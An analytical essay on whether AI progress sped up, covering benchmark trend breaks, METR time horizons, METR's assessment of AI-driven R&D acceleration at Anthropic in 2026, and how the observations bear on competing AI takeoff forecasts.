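AI Impacts' formula, which uses individual results instead of fitted lines, gives a similar answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, and o1-mini scored 136.6 twelve weeks later. At 6.4 points a year, that gain would have taken a little over 12 months, so o1-mini was about ten months early.

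Both figures depend on the earlier rate, and there are at least three reasonable choices:

| Earlier rate | Where it comes from | How early o1-mini was |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3 points a year | Breakpoint analysis, with data back to 2021 | 7 months |
| 6.4 points a year | Line through non-reasoning models, 2023 to early 2025 | 10 months |
| 3.0 points a year | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet only | 24 months |

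None of these is close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. To reach it, o1-mini would have had to score about 197. The best model in the data, from June 2026, scored 162.5.

The individual scores also make the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models less clear. Among models without reasoning, the record rose by 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, from 126.2 to 126.5, and by 11.1 points the following year, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. GPT-4's score has a 90% range more than nine points wide, so the small first-year gain may be a measurement error. If it is real, progress in models without reasoning also sped up, and reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

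### METR's revised time horizons

When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, it found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates in January 2026. It expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228, including an increase from 14 to 31 in those that take a person eight hours or more. METR also moved its tests to new software, which affected the results much less than the change in tasks did.

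| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means the horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year, and one of 89 days means about 17-fold. The figure for the whole period hardly changed because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023 and didn't retest them.

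Some of the apparent speed-up since 2023 came from changing the tasks. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This made the trend line steeper although the models had not changed. Growth was also faster in the later periods on the old tasks, so the revision enlarged a speed-up that was already there.

The newest horizons may be too high for other reasons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered them by up to 20%. Using other reasonable curves lowers them by up to 35%. Errors in the estimated task lengths might account for another 30%, though METR is very unsure of that figure. The estimated lengths of the 31 long tasks are especially doubtful, because METR timed people on only five of them.

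If all three reductions applied in full to the models of late 2025 and not at all to those of early 2024, the latest horizons would fall to 36% of their published values, a loss of about 1.5 doublings. At one doubling every 89 days, horizons doubled more than eight times in those two years. The loss would therefore lengthen the doubling time to about 108 days, which is still little more than half of 196 days.

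Time horizons give less support for a jump in September 2024. In the older METR data that Epoch AI used, the horizon was 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 22 minutes for o1-preview in September. Doubling every seven months from June would have given about 25 minutes. In October a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes. The margins of error are much larger than these differences, but o1-preview does not stand out as a jump in this series alone.

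### Could the speed-up be an artefact?

With so few points, a method can find a speed-up where there was none. Ho and colleagues ran their own breakpoint test on the data behind the first version of the ECI and also found a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just short of the twofold increase that the test required. When they ran the test on simulated histories in which progress never sped up, it wrongly found an acceleration in 38% of them on average. Even if the test never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds of one by only about 2.6. Both analyses also used much the same benchmark scores, so their agreement on the date is not independent confirmation.

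Epoch AI points out that the three measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hard on both, and both are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check, such as writing a good legal argument.

Epoch AI didn't detect a speed-up on WeirdML V2, which also involves programming with automatic scoring, so the speed-up could be narrower still. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't concentrated on that set-up in training. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the benchmark's results into task lengths and finds a doubling time of about five months, with no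 visible change in 2024. It too has little early data, with only a couple of models from before spring 2024, and language models estimated the task lengths.

The ECI and the time horizon may also agree because they share a fault. Both fit S-shaped curves to success rates and combine easy tests with harder ones. If the harder tests separate good models from slightly better ones more sharply, and the curves don't fully correct for this, steady progress will seem to speed up when models move from the easy tests to the hard ones. The ECI's harder tests include many recent mathematics and coding benchmarks, and the time horizon's are the longer software tasks, which came within reach at around the same time. The mathematics index could have the same fault. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark with less to combine, showed no speed-up, as expected under this explanation.

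This could account for part of the change in slope, but it doesn't easily explain the difference between models released at the same time. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 on the ECI, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best non-reasoning model until then, scored 135.2. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 two months after o1, and it still scored five points lower. Benchmarks that favour reasoning would exaggerate these gaps, but a change in the tests over time can't have produced them. The evidence that reasoning models brought a real advance is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular increase in the yearly rate.

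### A temporary gain from a new method

The speed-up may be real but short-lived. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, o1's advantage over GPT-4o came from a new kind of training rather than from much more training computation. Companies used little computation for this training at first, so they could increase it very quickly. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argues that if it grew tenfold every few months, it would become a large share of all training computation, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year.

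Ord is more pessimistic in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* Based on OpenAI's published results, Ord estimates that a gain requiring 100 times as much computation when a model answers typically requires 10,000 times as much when it is trained by reinforcement learning. Developers could increase training computation that much only because they started from a very low base, and most later gains would have to come from models that reason for longer, which makes every answer more expensive.

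Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, turn this idea into a model of the time horizon in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. Each curve rises quickly and then levels off, but the second rises as the first slows, so their product can look like one long exponential. They also show mathematically that a longer series of such curves keeps growing until the last one flattens. On this view, the earlier trend was itself produced by a succession of new methods, and it will end when new methods stop arriving.

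In Ge and colleagues' model, reasoning begins to slow in June 2026. They also fitted a single S-curve, in which the slowdown began in June 2025, but later results have not matched it. An S-curve of this kind starts to slow at its midpoint and levels off at twice that height. The best time horizons in mid-2025 were between one and a half and two hours, so the ceiling should have been three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in their data, reached nearly five hours that November, and even the low end of METR's range for its successor was above five. Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are, and the failure of their single curve supports that point.

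The expected slowdown was not visible in the ECI by June 2026, when reasoning models' scores were still rising at a steady rate. Even a temporary speed-up would leave a lasting gain, though. If the index jumped by 4.7 points, rose by 14 points a year for two years and then returned to 6.4 points a year, it would stay about 20 points above the old trend, which is equal to three years of progress at the old rate.

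### Rising tides and crashing waves

In the MIT study *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) examine whether progress is continuous across tasks, rather than over time as in all the evidence above. They contrast two ways AI might take over work. In a crashing wave, models go from nearly always failing at a narrow set of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, models get somewhat better at almost everything at once.

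The researchers took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in their jobs. They had 41 models attempt examples of these tasks, and people with experience of the work rated the answers, producing more than 60,000 ratings. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

Mertens and colleagues then looked at how much the success rate fell as tasks got longer. If it falls steeply, each improvement brings a narrow band of longer tasks within reach, whereas if it falls gradually, the improvement is spread over tasks of every length. For a model that succeeds 60% of the time, making the task ten times as long reduced success to about 53%. On METR's tasks, where they found a slope four times as steep, the same change would reduce it to about 34%.

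Computer and mathematical jobs in the MIT data also had a shallow slope, so METR's focus on software work doesn't fully explain the difference. Mertens and colleagues think it may arise because METR's tasks tend to have one correct result, while ordinary work has many acceptable ones. Their own set-up may also have contributed, since every task had to fit in a prompt and they asked for answers of no more than 700 words, which leaves out much of what makes a long project difficult.

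The best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The paper also gives a doubling time of 2.7 months for task length, which suggests faster growth than METR's estimate. But when success rates barely fall as tasks get longer, a small rise in success corresponds to a huge increase in task length, so the paper treats success rates as the better measure of progress.

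Progress can be a rising tide across tasks and still be sudden, as it would be if a new training method raised success on every task by 20 points overnight. Conversely, METR's horizon could grow at a steady rate while AI went from useless to reliable within months for workers in one occupation after another. The MIT series of leading models starts in the second quarter of 2024, at about the time of Epoch AI's breakpoint, so it lacks the earlier data needed to tell whether the trend changed then.

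## Claude Mythos Preview and the faster trend of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. On Anthropic's index, the model scored well above its predecessors' trend line. As with the first reasoning models about a year and a half earlier, researchers had to decide whether one new model meant the trend had changed, this time with even fewer data points.

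The index, AECI, is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's ECI. It works in much the same way, but Anthropic adds results from internal benchmarks to the public ones, so a score of 160 on AECI doesn't mean the same as 160 on the ECI. One advantage of the internal benchmarks is that other companies can't train their models for them. But outsiders can't check the scores, and Anthropic may work hardest on the abilities it has chosen to measure.

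### The size of the jump

Judging by Anthropic's graph, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 on AECI in February 2026, and Mythos Preview scored about 161 two months later. The record had been rising by about 15.7 points a year. At that rate, an eight-point gain would take about six months (8 ÷ 15.7 = 0.51 years). It took two months, so by AI Impacts' formula Mythos Preview was about four months early.

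Anthropic soon published numbers that don't have to be read off a graph. It fitted a straight line to the scores of eight models, up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, which puts the model about five months ahead of the trend. In 2024 o1-mini was at least seven months ahead on the ECI, so Mythos Preview was probably the smaller departure from trend.

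Anthropic's estimates of the change in slope seemed much larger. With a break at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times the old rate. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times the old rate. Both estimates include the same jump, spread over different lengths of time.

A one-off jump looks like a large change of slope at first, and the apparent change shrinks as time passes. Suppose Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line and the underlying rate never changed. Measured over the two months since Opus 4.6, the jump would appear to add 35 points a year, and growth would seem to have tripled. Over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5, it would appear to add 15 or so, and growth would seem to have doubled. Over a full year, it would add only 5.8 points, making growth about 1.4 times the old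 rate. The figure of 4.28 depended on a period that contained only two models.

It also implies a gain of about 11 points, instead of eight, in two months. The graph reading may be slightly off, or Anthropic's fitted line may not have passed exactly through Opus 4.6's score. If 11 is right, Mythos Preview was six or seven months early.

### Other measures of the same model

The writer Ramez Naam used Claude Opus to convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, and on that scale Mythos Preview was near the trend. The conversion was rough, and its score for at least one older model, Claude 3 Opus, didn't match the one Epoch AI had published. But even a perfect conversion could make the jump smaller, because Epoch AI's record includes every company's models. If a company is three points behind the record and then releases a model three points ahead of it, the company's best score rises by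 six points, but the record rises by only three.

METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its time-horizon results on 8 May, estimating a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a wide margin of error. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. At one doubling every 89 days, the horizon would have reached about 19 hours by April. If Anthropic had instead made six months of progress in those two months, the horizon would have reached about 50 hours. METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so its estimate couldn't distinguish between these two cases.

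The 80% horizon was still within measurable range, at just over three hours. This was about twice the record as of April, which was 1.5 hours. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, so one doubling is roughly three months of progress at the rate since 2024. This gives little support for a large jump, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule one out.

A more extreme figure came from a participant in a forum discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, the document Anthropic published with the model. The participant had a method for converting scores on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified into time horizons. By this method, Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% implied that the horizon had grown 5.7-fold in 61 days, a doubling time of 24 days. The participant had never published the method because the benchmark's real ceiling is below 100% and unknown.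 If every problem is solvable, a score of 93.9% means the model's odds of solving a problem are about 15 to 1. If faulty problems put the ceiling at 95%, the model solved 98.8% of the solvable problems, which means odds of about 85 to 1. The assumed ceiling could therefore change the estimated horizon enormously.

### What might have caused it

People offered several explanations in the spring of 2026, and each predicts something different about later models.

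| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Chance, or Anthropic catching up with rivals | Later models return to the old line |
| An unusually large training run | Large models keep a fixed lead over the old line, and smaller ones stay on it |
| Better skills as an agent | Later models lead mostly on long tasks that involve using tools |
| AI speeding up AI research | The lead over the old line keeps growing, eventually for models of every size |

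In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered chance, agentic skill and the training run as possible explanations for the faster trend, and thought that such a large increase in training compute might be unsustainable. Mythos Preview was reportedly the first of a new class of models larger than Opus. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic had used about 10²⁷ operations to train it. That roughly fits the industry's long-run trend for the largest models, so the training run may have been unusual only for Anthropic.

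Anthropic credited human researchers with the progress. In interviews, the people behind the gains it could identify said they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic considered these interviews its most direct evidence on the question, but they were also the evidence it was least able to publish. A new method discovered by people would probably produce a one-time jump in capability unless more such discoveries followed.

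Some evidence supported the fourth explanation too. In an informal poll, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It thought that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt estimated that a real fourfold gain would make progress 1.75 times as fast, but thought the fourfold figure was very unlikely to be right.

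### The models that followed

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced and scored only one point above the old trend line, well within the usual error. Either the large training run or chance could explain Mythos Preview's score and still fit this result, since Opus 4.7 belongs to the smaller class of models. The result provides almost no evidence about whether AI was speeding up research, because Mythos Preview arrived too late to contribute much to a model that was nearly finished.

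In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. METR couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities, but thought the results fitted a "roughly on-trend capability advancement". This is evidence against a second large jump, but it doesn't show whether the trend had become steeper, because METR didn't specify a rate.

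The public ECI showed no new speed-up by then either. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 in November 2025, and the best model of June 2026 scored 162.5. The gain of 8.5 points in about seven months equals 14 to 15 points a year, close to the 15.5 Epoch AI had found for the period after the 2024 change. However, Gemini 3 Pro's score has a range of 151.5 to 158.4. That uncertainty alone could put the rate anywhere from about 7 to 19 points a year, so comparing these two scores could easily miss a modest speed-up.

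Anthropic's later models improved faster. METR (2026) studied Claude Mythos 5.2 before its November release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, in which the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model.

The estimated change in slope also stayed high. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more when it released Opus 5.5 in the autumn, and at about 1.7 times in the system card for its small model Haiku. By November, METR's estimate was 1.9 times. If Mythos Preview had been a one-off jump followed by growth at the old rate, the estimate should have fallen to about 1.4 times by then.

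Mowshowitz adds that the publicly released models, taken alone, fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change in the rate of progress. Only the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out, so the evidence for a lasting change comes largely from models that nobody outside the company can test.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers those unreleased models. It is the most thorough outside study of whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study ran inside the company from 12 August to 29 October and took the time of roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks,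 training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

METR didn't test the unreleased models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to them, and worked from Anthropic's records and the interviews. METR did learn when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. That date is more useful for measuring a trend than a release date, because some models are never released.

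Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence METR could publish came from AECI.

| Analysis | AECI growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
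| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one. According to METR, quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), Anthropic gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumed spread of task difficulty also moves the estimate from 1.1, which would mean hardly any speed-up, to 2.9. METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

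METR offers two explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later growth look too fast. Brinsa mentions that Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which would inflate the ratio too. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case comparing it with them could hide a real speed-up. The published scores don't show which explanation is right.

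METR believed in the speed-up partly because of other evidence, most of which Anthropic removed from the public version. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR disclosed where the redactions affected its conclusions and acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgment more than they should.

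Readers have some reason to trust it, because METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions and criticised its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. The private version of the Risk Report gave a central estimate just under two, with the possibility that the true figure was higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

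METR also disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times the old rate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

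That is evidence against the large training run as the cause of the faster trend over the whole year, but the run could still explain Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic could have used an unusually large amount of computation to train one model in the spring, even if its training computation grew no faster than usual over the year.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates in three steps how much help from AI a doubling would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

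1. Capability grows through more computing power and through better methods. If each normally contributes half, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, then methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the work done. Going two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much work.
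3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more work. After several months, Cotra suggests, the necessary gain may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff said in October that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which seems to match. But they were reacting with emojis to an informal poll, and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. Anthropic also calculated in April that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain of around 40 times, so even a real 12-fold gain would fall well short. Either Anthropic greatly underestimated how much faster work speeds up progress, or AI is responsible for less of the doubling than METR thinks.

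Hiring may explain part of the speed-up. One researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor, while another described trying far more ideas because AI saved a day or two of work on each. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

### Which shape fits best

On the evidence available in April, Mythos Preview was best described as a one-time jump of four or five months' progress on AECI, with at least an even chance that the jump was partly luck. The next public model fell on the earlier trend line, and no evidence required changing that line's slope.

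By November the evidence favoured a slope change at Anthropic rather than a jump alone. A jump of 5.8 points would raise a year's growth to about 1.4 times the old rate, which is below METR's entire main interval. The conclusion is only probable, because some of METR's alternative analyses give results low enough to fit a jump alone. A jump and a slope change may also have happened together, as they apparently did when reasoning models arrived.

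The evidence for a speed-up across the whole industry is weaker. METR's figure of 1.4 suggests a smaller speed-up, and the ECI had shown none by June. OpenAI and Google may have sped up since then or may have better unreleased models, but no outside group has published a comparable study of either company.

The evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a new METR task set with longer, more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models were weaker at tasks that required judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, newer models such as Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below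 the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this work within a year. METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so nobody can yet tell whether progress on them has also sped up.

Smooth acceleration is harder to separate from a slope change. Cotra's third step implies that AI's help must keep growing at just the right pace to hold progress at a constant faster rate. If the help grows faster than that, the curve bends upwards. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The rising estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are consistent with an accelerating curve, but they come from different sets of models, and the differences between them are well within the margin of error.

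Another year of scores could distinguish these shapes. With an old rate of 15.5 points a year and a gain of about 29.5 in the year to October 2026, a rate that changed once and stayed there would add about another 29.5 points in the next year. If the rate climbed steadily from 15.5 during that year and continues to climb at the same pace, the next gain would be about 57. If Anthropic returns to the old rate, the gain would be about 15.5. A gentler acceleration that began earlier would be harder to recognise, and METR warns that models are increasingly saturating Anthropic's benchmarks, which could hide the difference.

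## What each observation says about takeoff

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed led several well-known forecasters to announce in November 2026 that they expected superintelligence sooner. Whether they should also have changed their minds about takeoff depends on what they had expected beforehand. The main positions in the takeoff debate differ over whether any measure will break from its trend and, if so, which one and at what stage.

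### Christiano: fast but continuous

Paul Christiano proposed the best-known test of a gradual takeoff. He expects world output to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today, so even this "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth the world economy has ever had. Christiano thinks AI that can produce 50% annual growth will probably come years before AI that can produce 100%.

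History mostly fits the pattern. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found such cases only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period for which the figures are very rough.

Christiano's main argument is that when many people work on a technology and spend a lot of money on it, they find many small improvements, so the technology improves fairly smoothly. He expects big jumps mostly in fields that few people have worked on.

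However, his test measures the economy, not AI itself. As *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out, AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on GDP until just before it transforms the economy. A reply to that post works through a case where AI can replace human workers completely, human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which raises total output from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output grows from 1/81 to 1, which raises total output from 1.01 to 2. That is just short of a doubling, so with a little ordinary growth, this case narrowly passes Christiano's test.

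If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the economy's first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only 0.125. The economy has grown by about 12% in the previous four years, so this case fails the test, even though AI output grew at a steady rate in both cases.

### Yudkowsky: an abrupt break near the end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for over two decades, debated these questions in writing with Christiano in autumn 2021. He described a world economy that grows at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, with no explosive growth first. In this scenario, weaker AI changes the economy little, partly because regulation keeps useful but imperfect systems out of sectors such as housing and healthcare.

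His main analogy is human evolution. Our ancestors' stone tools gave little hint that humans would one day land on the moon, and he thinks AI could cross a similar threshold, after which its abilities would grow far more quickly. He thinks AI could take two hours or a couple of years to go from below human ability to far above it.

Yudkowsky told Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the discussions, that he would expect any one measurable trend to hold for the next result, partly because developers optimise for benchmarks. He thought his predictions would differ from Christiano's over a large collection of benchmarks, where he expected more of them to rise above trend than Christiano did.

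### Davidson: a feedback loop driven by computing power

The researcher Tom Davidson built a model in which an AI's ability depends on *effective compute*, the computation used to train it multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. In the model, better AI automates more tasks. According to the slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, this automation attracts more investment and speeds up hardware progress, both of which lead to better AI.

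This loop has no obvious starting date. Astral Codex Ten describes AI doing 1% of the work of building the next AI, then 2%, 5%, 50% and eventually all of it. If AI did its share instantly and nothing else held up the work, a 5% share would make research about 1.05 times as fast, a 50% share twice as fast, and a 90% share ten times as fast. On an index that rises 15 points a year, the 5% share would add less than one point a year, too little to notice. So Davidson's model predicts smooth acceleration, in which departures from the old trend stay tiny for years and then become very large.

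In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gives probabilities for how long it will take to go from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, assuming AGI arrives by 2100.

| Takeoff takes less than | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | – |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% |

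Davidson expects AI to automate AI research first, which makes takeoff look faster in the economy. He expects that by the time AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it will already be doing more than 20% of AI research.

### The AI Futures Project: automated researchers

The AI Futures Project expects a similar but shorter loop that runs mainly inside AI companies, as in its scenario *AI 2027*. The group's key milestone is now the superhuman AI researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

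In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. On their view, progress at leading companies should speed up well before automation is complete, and anyone who extends the old rate should underestimate progress by a growing margin.

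### Erdil: many inputs and a longer path

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the loop will probably stall. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil says the crux is the *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed supply of computing power and a roughly fixed supply of data, and each gain speeds up the next until the field makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10–20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%.

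Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had earlier compared AI to the Industrial Revolution in the podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. More horsepower was only part of that change, which also involved farming, transport, law, finance and the move to cities. If AI is similar, very intelligent systems will transform the economy only alongside many other changes. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Erdil expects progress to continue before then, with AI able to beat any video game on the Steam store by the end of 2027.

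### What each position predicts

These researchers were mostly arguing about AI, not about other people's forecasts, so the second column is largely inference.

| Position | Forecast misses | Trend departures | Measure and stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Few large misses in well-funded fields if forecasters extend trends | Acceleration, with few large jumps | World output and well-funded technologies, before and during takeoff |
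| Yudkowsky | Frequent surprises, hard to specify in advance | Some upward breaks on benchmarks, then an abrupt one | General ability, mostly close to the end |
| Davidson | Growing underestimates by people who ignore AI's contribution | Tiny at first, then large | Share of tasks automated, especially from 20% onwards |
| AI Futures Project | Large underestimates by people who extend the old rate | A steepening trend that feeds on itself | Pace of AI research at leading companies, as coding and research are automated |
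| Erdil | Benchmarks can beat forecasts while the economy lags | Speed-ups that fade without more computing power, data and other inputs | Output across many industries, over a decade or more |

AI beating a benchmark forecast is compatible with every position in the table. A large departure from trend is more informative, but only about the positions that include a prediction for that measure at that stage.

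### Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sharply shortened his forecast for superintelligence in the autumn of 2026. Earlier that year, he would have put it at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

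Mathematics was a major reason. According to Patel, AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could solve hardly any school competition problems in 2024, won an Olympiad gold medal in 2025, and then solved open research problems, including a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Two years earlier, Patel had asked the head of Anthropic why language models couldn't make discoveries by connecting ideas from different fields, which they were now doing constantly.

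This is good evidence for shorter timelines. If AI reaches a level years before someone expected, that person should usually expect the later levels sooner too. But the list has no scale, so it can't show whether progress jumped, sped up or continued at the same rate.

Patel's claim about takeoff, that automated research will produce many years of progress in one, needs a separate argument. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI excels at. Companies care whether a new method works and don't much mind if nobody understands why, so a system that keeps trying combinations of known ideas could achieve a lot. For example, the researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years earlier than they did.

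The argument might be right, but the surprising results in mathematics support only part of it. They show that AI can solve well-defined problems, but not how much faster AI research goes when AI does more of the work, or how soon the easy discoveries run out. Patel's figures from inside AI companies address these questions more directly. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Davidson and the AI Futures Project had predicted rapid change on this kind of measure.

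Patel became more impressed by AI in some respects, but still maintains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that many of that month's revisions looked like corrections of an earlier failure to update. That seems true of some of them. A forecaster who makes a large revision in one month may have ignored a steady trend for a year.

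Timelines and takeoff aren't completely separate, though. Suppose world output first doubles in a single year in 2030. For the takeoff to count as slow under Christiano's test, output would have to double between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029 at the latest. AI had no large effect on GDP in 2026, so growth would have to average about 25% a year from 2027 to 2029. The earlier the one-year doubling comes, the less time the economy has to double gradually first. Faster-than-forecast progress can therefore make a slow takeoff in GDP less likely without being evidence about whether AI's abilities will jump.

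### Which departures count

The jump that came with reasoning models in 2024 was worth less than a year of progress on most estimates. Humans developed the new training method, so the jump is little evidence of what happens when AI automates research. The jump slightly favours Yudkowsky's expectation that more benchmark trends would break upwards. But Christiano's position allows for small jumps, and Erdil's is compatible with a new method producing a temporary gain.

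Anthropic's speed-up in 2026 is much more relevant, because METR attributes most of it to AI. Davidson and the AI Futures Project had both predicted that AI would speed up research before replacing the researchers. The size of the speed-up surprised even the AI Futures Project, which had predicted the direction correctly but not the date.

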